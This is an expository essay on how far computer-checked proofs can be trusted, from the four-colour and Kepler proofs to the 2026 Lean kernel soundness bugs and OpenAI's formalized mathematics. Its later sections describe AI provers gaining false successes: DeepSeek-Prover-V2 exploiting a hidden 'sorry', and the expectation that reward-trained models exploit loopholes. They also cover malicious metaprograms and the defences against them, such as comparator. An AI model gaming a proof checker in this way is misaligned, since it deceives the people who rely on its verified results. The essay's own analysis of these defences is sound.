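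In 2000 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research set out to prove part of the 1990s code correct, mainly to test what proof assistants could do. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had proved the right statement about the code. Gonthier wrote in *Formal Proof* (2008) that the only solution was to formalize the proof of the whole theorem. An error in the code's specification would then leave a gap that the kernel would reject. He finished in 2005, using Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

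The formal proof does not spell out the 20 million cases. Gonthier wrote a checking program in Coq's own language and proved once, for every configuration cf:

check_reducible(cf) = true ⇒ cf is reducible

For each of the 633 configurations, the kernel then only has to run the program and check that it returns "true". It accepts the result by the same kind of rule that lets Lean accept 2 + 3 = 5, and the proof contains no record of the run. Apart from the description of the configuration, each of these proofs is two lines long.

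This was the easiest part, and it took a few months of part-time work. The pictures took years. Mathematicians often settle questions about maps by pointing at a drawing, so Gonthier needed a substitute that a kernel could use. He represented a map as a finite set of points, called darts, with three functions e, n and f. Repeating one of them leads around an edge, a corner or a region, and applying f, then n, then e leads back to the starting dart. If E, N and F count the cycles of the three functions, D the darts and C the connected pieces, the map counts as planar when

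E + N + F = D + 2C

An ordinary map has two darts for each edge, so D = 2E. For a map in one piece, the equation becomes N − E + F = 2, which is Euler's formula. With this definition, a program can test by counting whether a map is planar.

### Why the referees could not certify Hales's proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The referees worked on it for three years and believed it was correct, but they could not check it thoroughly, as Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) recount in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. The proof had too many small components, and no general idea behind them that would let a reader tell whether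 each was right. The referees tested many specific claims and found them essentially correct every time, which is good evidence, but they checked only a sample. The *Annals* published a short version in 2005 and put the unreviewed code on its website.

Hales had already announced a project, Flyspeck, to produce a formal proof. Twenty-two people signed its final report, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015). The formal statement describes a packing by the set V of the centres of its balls, which have radius 1, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

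πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. The word "density" does not occur in it, but a short calculation brings it back. A ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere 4πr³/3, so n balls fill n/r³ of the sphere, apart from those that stick out at the edge. By the formula, n/r³ is at most π/√18 + c/r, and the last term vanishes as r grows.

The proof first reduces this claim about infinitely many balls to one about a few balls near a central one. A ball that touches the central ball has weight 1, and the weight falls steadily to 0 as the distance between centres grows from 2 to 2.52. The reduced claim is that the weights never add up to more than 12. Any cluster that broke this limit would correspond to a graph of a restricted kind that Hales calls tame. Computers had to do three things to rule out such clusters.

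The first was to list every tame graph. A program that had been proved correct in Isabelle went through about two billion graphs and confirmed that a list of 18,762 graphs is complete.

Flyspeck's next step was to prove several hundred inequalities in up to six variables. As a simple example, suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Since x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most about 1.11, the difference is at least −0.11, which doesn't prove the claim. This estimate treats x and arctan x as if they could vary independently, a weakness it shares with the Linux verifier. Flyspeck's method takes the value at the midpoint, about 0.517, and limits how far the function can move from it. This gives a lower bound of 0.108, which proves the claim. Flyspeck's actual inequalities had to be split into more than 23,000 pieces, and the proof assistant HOL Light needed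 about 5,000 processor-hours for them because it proved every arithmetic step as a theorem.

The remaining computation eliminated the graphs. Each graph gives a system of inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy, so the graph is ruled out if the system has no solution. For example, the system might be x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with a new variable y, and keeping only the fact that y ≥ 4, turns the first inequality into x + y ≤ 3. But adding x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4 gives x + y ≥ 6, which is a contradiction. In a large system, the hard part is finding which inequalities to add and what to multiply each one by. An untrusted program found these multipliers, and HOL Light did the additions. It verified 43,078 such systems in about 15 hours.

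The formalization corrected hundreds of small errors. The worst was in the main estimate, the most technical part of the original text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) repairs it. The referees were right to believe the theorem, but they had missed this error. The team also found a bug in the original program for listing graphs. By luck, the faulty lines never ran in the 1998 proof, but they left two graphs out of an early draft of the new version. Hales and colleagues formalized a reworked proof, so they don't claim to have verified the original one.

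### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, form a Pythagorean triple. Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer can check a successful division in a second, but their proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

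They gave each number i a variable x_i, which is true if i goes into one part and false if it goes into the other. Every triple adds two conditions, or clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses, and the task is to show that no assignment of true and false satisfies them all. One program split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the placement of 12 to 49 of the numbers. Another program, a SAT solver, refuted every case. The two steps together took 35,000 processor-hours, or about two days on 800 processors.

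The solver writes its refutation as a list of new clauses that ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check most steps, a checker assumes that the new clause is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For example, a solver might start with the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c), and add "a" as its first new clause. If a were false, (a or b) would force b to be true and (a or not b) would force it to be false, so the checker accepts "a". With a true, (not a or c) forces c to be true and (not a or not c) forces it to be false, so the checker accepts the empty clause and the refutation is complete.

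The format also permits some steps that do not follow logically but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Heule and colleagues used such a step to put the number 2,520 in the first part, which is harmless because the two parts are interchangeable. A further proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

Even compressed, the whole proof took up 14 terabytes, so the researchers published only the description of how to split the problem, which fits into 68 gigabytes. Anyone can regenerate the proof from it in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Another group rebuilt the proof in a more detailed format of 389 terabytes and ran it through a checker that had itself been formally verified. This took 2,608 processor-days. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) adds that the proof settles the problem only if the formula expresses it correctly.

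People can see part of the reason why 7,825 fails. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. But only the computation shows why those four numbers must be placed that way. Heule and colleagues write that, to a human reader, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

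### Tymoczko's argument that mathematics became partly empirical

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, so a mathematician can read it through and know the theorem by reasoning alone. Nobody had surveyed the reducibility computation. Mathematicians believed its result because a computer had produced it and their experience with computers gave them grounds to think the machine and its program were reliable. Tymoczko therefore described the proof as a traditional one with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment, and concluded that mathematics now contains a theorem known partly from observation.

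Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary genius called Simon, whose results are so good that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. The only difference, he thought, is that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that relying on experience was nothing new in mathematics. Anyone who does a long sum on paper relies on the experience that they seldom make mistakes and that what they have written doesn't change. Long proofs by people raise the same difficulty. For example, the classification of the finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and most mathematicians who use it take nearly all of it on trust. Paul Teller objected that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. On his account, the computer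 changed only how the proof was checked.

Some of the dispute depends on Wittgenstein's distinction between experiments and calculations, which Secco and Pereira (2017) examine. An experiment could have come out differently, but a calculation that comes out differently contains a mistake. By that standard, the reducibility check is a calculation, even though people learn its result by watching a machine.

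Belief in the theorem depends on a physical process having worked, as Tymoczko argued, but Detlefsen and Luker were right that this is also true of pencil-and-paper proofs. In practice, what matters is how good the evidence is that the process worked, and formalization improved that evidence. The 1976 program was written for this one proof, so people had little independent evidence that it worked. Coq's kernel checks proofs on all sorts of subjects, so a fault in it has many more chances to show up.

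A formal proof does not, however, explain why the theorem is true. Thomas, who had helped to find the simpler proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

### Do proofs have to be read to be believed?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), written by three computer scientists and published in the same year as Tymoczko's paper, attacked the idea of proving programs correct. It describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at the blackboard, and then referees and other readers test it. Readers who like it restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. Trust in the proof grows through this process. More than fifty proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity are known, and each makes the law more credible. Most published theorems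 get no such attention, and few people ever come to believe them.

Proofs about programs cannot go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull. No one will read 20,000 lines of substitutions or tell a friend about them. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people could accept such a proof only on blind faith, and that verification was bound to fail.

They also objected that people's wishes for a program are informal, so no formal proof can cover the step from those wishes to the specification. Specifications of real systems fill volumes (the French railways had more than 3,000 pay rates) and keep changing. Worse, they argued, a programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" may remove safeguards, which will make the eventual failure more severe.

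Leslie Lamport answered in a *Letter to the Editor* that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not a matter for "a general election". W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a proof checker in the same way. Asperti and colleagues later added that a proof is meant both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A machine can do the certifying, which leaves people free to look for an explanation.

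The reply about compilers seems to me the strongest, because it accepts that trust has a social origin but moves that trust from individual proofs to the checker. Users test a checker, examine its code and write competing ones, and every proof it accepts benefits from that work. One of De Millo and colleagues' own examples also counts against their argument, because it shows that careful, motivated readers sometimes miss an error. An American and a Japanese group had obtained contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's error. Only a third proof shifted opinion towards one of the results.

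Their forecast was also poor. By 2009 people had verified an optimizing compiler and parts of operating systems. When a program changes, its developers can run the checker again without anyone having to reread anything. Lipton himself, in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), called Appel and Haken's work a great achievement but noted that no human can check it.

The objection about specifications has held up. Maurer conceded at the time that a correctness proof has a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. The travel agency's contract that omitted the city is a failure of the informal step.

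### What people audit instead

Before formalization, a referee for the *Annals* had to be an expert in geometry and follow the argument line by line. Auditing the formal version takes less reading. Hales and colleagues write that only a small part of the audit needs specialized mathematics and that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest.

Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem shows how much the choice of statement affects what a reader has to check. He first proved that every planar hypermap of a certain kind is four-colourable, but then realized that a sceptic would have to work through about 5,000 lines of definitions to see that this was the four-colour theorem. So he proved a second version about regions of the ordinary plane, whose statement depends on about 40 lines of topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

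Those few lines still need careful reading. Gonthier defines a corner as a point on the edge of at least three regions, and calls two regions adjacent if they share a border point that is not a corner. Without the exception for corners, five slices of a pie would all be adjacent at the centre and would need five colours, so the theorem would be false. Regions must also be connected, since a country with distant exclaves can have far more neighbours. For the Pythagorean triples, the text to check is the 19-line C program that writes out the clauses.

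The Flyspeck project made its definitions easier to audit by proving a theorem about them. The theorem confirms, for example, that the formal square root of x ≥ 0 is non-negative and gives x when squared, and that π/4 is the sum of the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ⋯. Readers can compare these facts with what they learned at school instead of tracing each definition through the library.

The checker also has to be audited. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The team also replayed the main argument in a separate system, HOL Zero. Mark Adams, who worked out how to audit the project, advises auditors to assume that the author may have cheated, because someone under pressure to finish could deliberately exploit a flaw.

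The team considers the link between two proof systems to be the weakest point. The proof that the list of tame graphs is complete is in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof is in HOL Light, which takes this result as an assumption. An auditor has to compare the hand-translated statement and definitions with the originals symbol by symbol, and then check that both systems used the same 18,762 graphs.

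## The Lean checker and the faults found in it in 2026

HOL Light, which checked most of the Kepler proof, has a kernel of a few hundred lines. Developers who train AI models to write formal proofs increasingly use Lean, whose official kernel is a C++ program of several thousand lines. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight faults that could have let someone prove a false statement. One of them had caused Lean to accept a "disproof" of a famous conjecture. People found at least five of the eight faults with the help of AI models.

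### What Lean's kernel has to do

Lean runs tactics in a component called the elaborator, which also fills in what the author left out and does its own type checking. Bugs in the elaborator should do no harm, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

The kernel compares terms with types, and it also generates a principle of induction, called a recursor, whenever someone defines a type by listing the ways to build its members. For the natural numbers, the list is "zero" and "the successor of a number", and the recursor lets users prove something about every number by handling those two cases. The recursor also includes rules for computing. Until August 2026, the kernel installed the recursors it generated without checking them.

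When the kernel calculates with large numbers, it calls GMP, an arithmetic library from outside the Lean project. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The kernel also depends on Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory, so both GMP and the runtime belong to the trusted base.

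### Three axioms, a placeholder and a compiler

Lean's three standard axioms are:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if someone forms a new type by treating related things as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction, then related things give equal members of the new type.
- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type has a member, one can obtain a member, without any method for finding it. Together with the other two, this gives the law that every proposition is either true or false.

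A user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts it for any statement, even a false one, and prints a warning. The command that lists a theorem's axioms shows an extra axiom if the proof depends on `sorry`.

The tactic `native_decide` proves claims that a program can check, such as that a certain large number is prime. With the related tactic `decide`, the kernel evaluates the program step by step. `native_decide` instead compiles the program to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom that the answer is right. This is much faster, but it puts the whole compiler into the trusted base. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`, the proposition from which everything follows. They recommend that anyone scoring AI provers forbid the tactic or restrict it carefully. The proofs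 that the company Harmonic announced as its AI system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`, so Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

The list of axioms can be wrong. A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean builds it, which is how people write new tactics. These metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote one that produced a proof of `False` without any suspicious axiom in the list. Niels Voss collected this and similar episodes in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). Voss believes that Limperg's example led to lean4checker, a tool that rechecks a compiled file with the kernel without rerunning the file's tactics.

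### Three DeepSeek proofs that proved nothing

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of its claimed successes were not proofs. One was for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark. The other two were for problems in PutnamBench and came from the smaller 7-billion-parameter model.

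All three relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits. In the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, a failed search could leave a hidden `sorry`. A mismatch between universe levels, the labels Lean uses to rank types, then suppressed the usual warning, so Lean reported success even though the kernel had never accepted an ordinary proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the bug was fixed in Lean 4.20.0, but Voss remembers an accidental fix in 4.13.0. He adds that listing the axioms would have exposed the problem.

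The kernel made no mistake here, and DeepSeek may not have intended to cheat. A developer who rewards a model whenever Lean reports success also rewards any trick that makes Lean report success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained this way to exploit every loophole that raises their reward.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows another false success outside the kernel, with a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks next to a few nonsensical lines presented as a proof of the theorem. The security company's researchers were using GPT-5.6 to review code when they found the fault in the function that extracts part of a string of text. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists two repairs to this function, one for a memory error and one for a mismatch between its logical definition and the code that runs.

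### Comparator

When Lean checks a stranger's proof in the same process that built it, the stranger's code runs alongside the kernel. Comparator, a tool from the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), separates the two and takes the precautions that Lean's manual recommends for high-risk proofs. The recipient supplies a trusted challenge file with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and confirms that the theorem and the definitions it uses match the challenge file. It rejects any axiom not on a short approved list, which excludes `sorry` and `native_decide`. A kernel in a fresh process then checks the exported proof.

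An earlier tool, SafeVerify, works similarly. Its programmer, who goes by GasStationManager, had been building a website where people could submit problems and a machine would check the proofs, and users had found ways to cheat. In December 2025 Rute described comparator as at best a beta version and did not know whether anyone was using it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator would have caught the `apply?` fault, but their description of the fault suggests that it would, since there was no properly checked theorem for comparator to export. Comparator cannot help if the challenge file has the wrong statement. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 about extra axioms and malicious metaprograms, and also about small errors in a statement that let someone prove it on a technicality.

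The first soundness bug of that summer shows why the separation matters. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. While checking part of a proof, the kernel gives temporary names to the things that part assumes, and these names must not appear in the finished result. The kernel enforced this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The fix adds the missing check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process could exploit the fault, so users of comparator were safe, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

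### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

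*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by the forum user skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' post-mortem at length. The fault concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. For such a tree, the kernel makes its own special version of the list type. A type can have a parameter that none of its members use, which the developers call a phantom parameter. The kernel dropped the value supplied for that parameter from its special version without first checking it, so it could accept an invalid definition. The elaborator does check these parameters, so an ordinary source file could not trigger the fault, but a metaprogram could do so by sending a definition straight to the kernel.

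On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Within an hour the developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the parameters before they disappear. Comparator had not protected against the fault this time, because the bad definition was part of the exported data that the kernel read in the fresh process.

Nanoda did check the phantom parameters. It had a different bug, in how it handled expressions that take one field out of a larger object. Its developers fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar's proof hid the nonsense in a form that versions of nanoda without the fix also accepted. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become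 good enough to find them.

Lawrence Paulson of the Isabelle project wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he was not gloating, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. It fixed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). One was in Lean's system for splitting code into modules. Another let a user's names clash with names the kernel generates for nested types. In the third, which also affected comparator, the kernel failed to recognize some universe levels that could turn out to be the level of propositions, where special rules apply.

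### Three more routes to a proof of False

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three of the eight faults, which he had found with the company's internal models. Each made it possible to prove `False`. The repairs came out in Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August and again in 4.34.0 on 14 September.

One fault was in the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal. The test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet reject that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. Once it had confirmed the first two equalities, a and c were in the same group, so it then accepted that they were equal. Because the result depended on which pairs had been checked before, someone could construct a recursor whose type did not match its rule for computing. The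 developers replaced the groups with a plain list of pairs already checked.

Another fault involved the difference between proofs and data. Lean counts any two proofs that an even number exists as equal, even if one uses 2 and the other uses 4. If a user could extract the number from a proof, they could derive 2 = 4, so the kernel forbids extracting it. But when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated it as not being one and skipped this safeguard. It now rejects such expressions.

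The last fault was in the runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could overflow the 32-bit counter and make the runtime free an object that was still in use. They could then use the resulting memory corruption to prove `False`. The counter now freezes when it reaches its limit.

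The developers also added defences that were not needed to stop any known exploit. The kernel now checks the recursors it generates, and it does not compute any number that takes up more than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit.

The release notes attribute these discoveries to adversarial testing. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager about whether AI models will cheat in Lean, thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of the faults deliberately. According to the notes, all three faults needed specially constructed input. The faults matter to someone who receives a proof from an untrusted source, but hardly at all to a mathematician who checks an ordinary file they wrote.

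### How independent are the other kernels?

A presentation from Lean (2026) names four kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and Lean4Lean in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another to a public site that the project runs. People have used such kernels on the largest AI proofs. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed when community members ran it through checkers they had built themselves. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, which reports on the Riemann proof, argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another.

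Four of the summer's eight faults allow a small test of that argument, because the release notes and the post-mortem describe what happened in other kernels.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| unchecked phantom parameters | does not have it, though older versions had another bug | has the same fault |
| equality answers that depended on earlier questions | catches both known exploits | no information |
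| data extracted from proofs | accepted the same false proof | probably does not have it |
| overflowing counter | not affected | no information |

Two of the four faults appeared in a second kernel. Lean4Lean had the first because its author, Mario Carneiro, copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Lean4Lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so a recipient worried about the overflowing counter would do better to use nanoda. Writing a kernel in another language removes some causes of shared errors, but programmers who copy the same design or misunderstand the same rule can still make the same mistake.

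Still, each of the four would have failed in at least one of the other two kernels if the recipient had a current version and the developers are right about Lean4Lean and the third fault. Fooling several kernels at once requires a fault they all share or a separate one for each, as in the Collatz case.

DeMillo and Lipton, who attacked program verification in a 1979 paper with a third author, return to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They cite what Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" as evidence that formal proof only moves trust into software nobody can fully inspect. They blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean, but according to the post-mortem the two bugs were unrelated. The fault about extracting data from proofs would have been a fair example of a shared blind spot. They are also wrong to say that a reader of a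 machine-checked paper has to trust the AI system's reasoning. Their concern about the compiler is better founded. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, so reading the kernel's source would not reveal it. Using kernels written in different languages helps here too, because they need different compilers.

Carneiro also wants to prove in Lean that Lean4Lean accepts only what Lean's rules allow. To do this, he has to define the rules mathematically and reason about every part of the program. While developing Lean4Lean, he found a soundness bug in the official kernel, which its developers fixed in 2025. The phantom-parameter fault shows that the proof did not yet cover inductive types. A complete proof would have had to deal with the missing check.

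### From a proof in Lean to a fact about numbers

Even if the kernel has no faults, it can accept a false theorem if Lean's theory T is unsound. T is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent theory may still prove something false.

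For many famous theorems, consistency is enough. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain the relevant distinction between Π₁ and Σ₁ statements. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this test", and a Σ₁ statement has the form "at least one number passes this test", where the test is one that a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is Π₁. Suppose that T proves it.

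1. If the conjecture is false, there is a particular even number k that is not the sum of two primes.
2. A program can confirm this by trying every pair of primes below k, which takes a finite number of steps.
3. T contains ordinary arithmetic, so it can reproduce any finite calculation. It therefore proves that k is not the sum of two primes.
4. T also proves that every even number from 4 upwards is such a sum, and hence that k is.
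5. T has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, the conjecture is true. The argument does not require T's axioms about infinite sets to be true, or even to describe anything. Someone who thinks infinite sets are a useful fiction can still accept the result, as long as the fiction is consistent. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that does.

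The argument fails for claims that something exists. Let U be T plus an axiom stating that T is inconsistent, meaning that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent, no such number exists, so U proves a false Σ₁ statement. U is still consistent, because a contradiction in U would yield a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If a proof supplies the actual number, anyone can test it, but a proof that uses `Classical.choice` may not supply one.

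The Collatz conjecture is neither Π₁ nor Σ₁ as it stands. It says that for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches 1. If one sequence grew forever, no finite calculation would show that it never comes back down, so step 2 would have no counterpart. Trusting a proof or disproof of the conjecture requires more than the consistency of T.

Kang and Kim apply the same distinction to computer security. The claim that a program has no exploit is a Π₁ statement, so one exploit refutes it, but no finite number of passed tests can establish it. The same is true of the claim that Lean's kernel will never accept a proof of `False`, so testing alone cannot show that the eight repaired faults were the only ones.

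### Why Lean cannot vouch for its own theory

Most mathematicians take Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory as their official foundation. According to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), Lean's type theory is only slightly stronger. Lean sorts its types into an endless series of universes, each a member of the next. Inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual operations on smaller sets, play a similar role in set theory. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is consistent exactly when set theory with the axiom of choice remains consistent after assuming any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have studied these assumptions for about a century without finding a contradiction, and most expect that there is none.

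This makes Lean's consistency about as well supported as that of the set theory people already use, but it does not prove consistency without assumptions. Gödel's second theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem does not rule out Carneiro's project, because a proof that a program follows Lean's rules doesn't have to show that the rules are consistent. According to the post-mortem, the phantom-parameter bug was a mistake in the program, not a flaw in the underlying theory, and a finished Lean4Lean would address mistakes of that kind. In principle, Lean can prove the consistency of a version of itself with fewer universes. But the proof needs more universes than the theory it is about, so it cannot reassure anyone who doubts the universes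 themselves.

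## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases: whether formal statements match the papers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October it released 722 more manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. A soundness bug could in principle invalidate such a proof, but a mistranslation of the paper into Lean is the more common risk. AI systems now do most of this translation, called autoformalization, and Lean's kernel cannot compare the result with the paper.

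### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers that it can. In the paper's example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and longer as its speed grows without limit, while the total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but nearly cancel, so the force that balances them remains smooth.

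About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The Clay Institute's official text for the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. C and D say that some smooth starting state and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Because C allows a force and A does not, a proof of C would leave open whether an unforced fluid ever breaks down. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write the problem because they assume it makes no difference. Someone who hears that "Navier–Stokes is solved" may therefore be thinking of a different theorem from the one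 OpenAI claims, even before any translation into Lean.

In September, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but that further scrutiny was to come. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* lists the Clay Institute's conditions for the prize: publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years in print, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute could not consider the prize before the autumn of 2028.

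Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean as a new kind of time stamp that people use to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related equations, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished. One commenter thought a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that people had carefully checked the Navier–Stokes statement by then.

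### The October manuscripts and the outside checks

The October release followed OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain mistakes, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

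OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and will add more. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results.

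A family can have a Lean proof that doesn't cover its best-known theorem. For example, one family concerns the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine how well each part of the inside conducts. According to one of OpenAI's manuscripts, they do, up to a change of coordinates, for smooth materials that may conduct better in some directions than in others. The change of coordinates has to be allowed because distorting the inside while leaving the surface alone gives the same measurements. The Lean proof that OpenAI published in this family is instead about rough materials for which the measurements do not determine the conductivity inside.

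Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, supplied part of what was missing. OpenAI's theorem covers smooth shapes in three or more dimensions, with measurements on any small patch of the boundary. Cârstea and Oksanen acknowledge that theirs covers only the three-dimensional ball, with measurements on the whole boundary and a material that is uniform outside the ball.

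On 8 October, before any automatic formalization began, Cârstea and Oksanen wrote their statement into a challenge file for comparator, the tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement. This prevented the AI models that helped write the proof from making the theorem easier. The formal statement replaces the surface measurements with the least energy that a given boundary voltage requires. Cârstea and Oksanen explain why two materials with equal energies also give equal measurements, but that explanation is not part of the formal theorem, so readers have to check it themselves.

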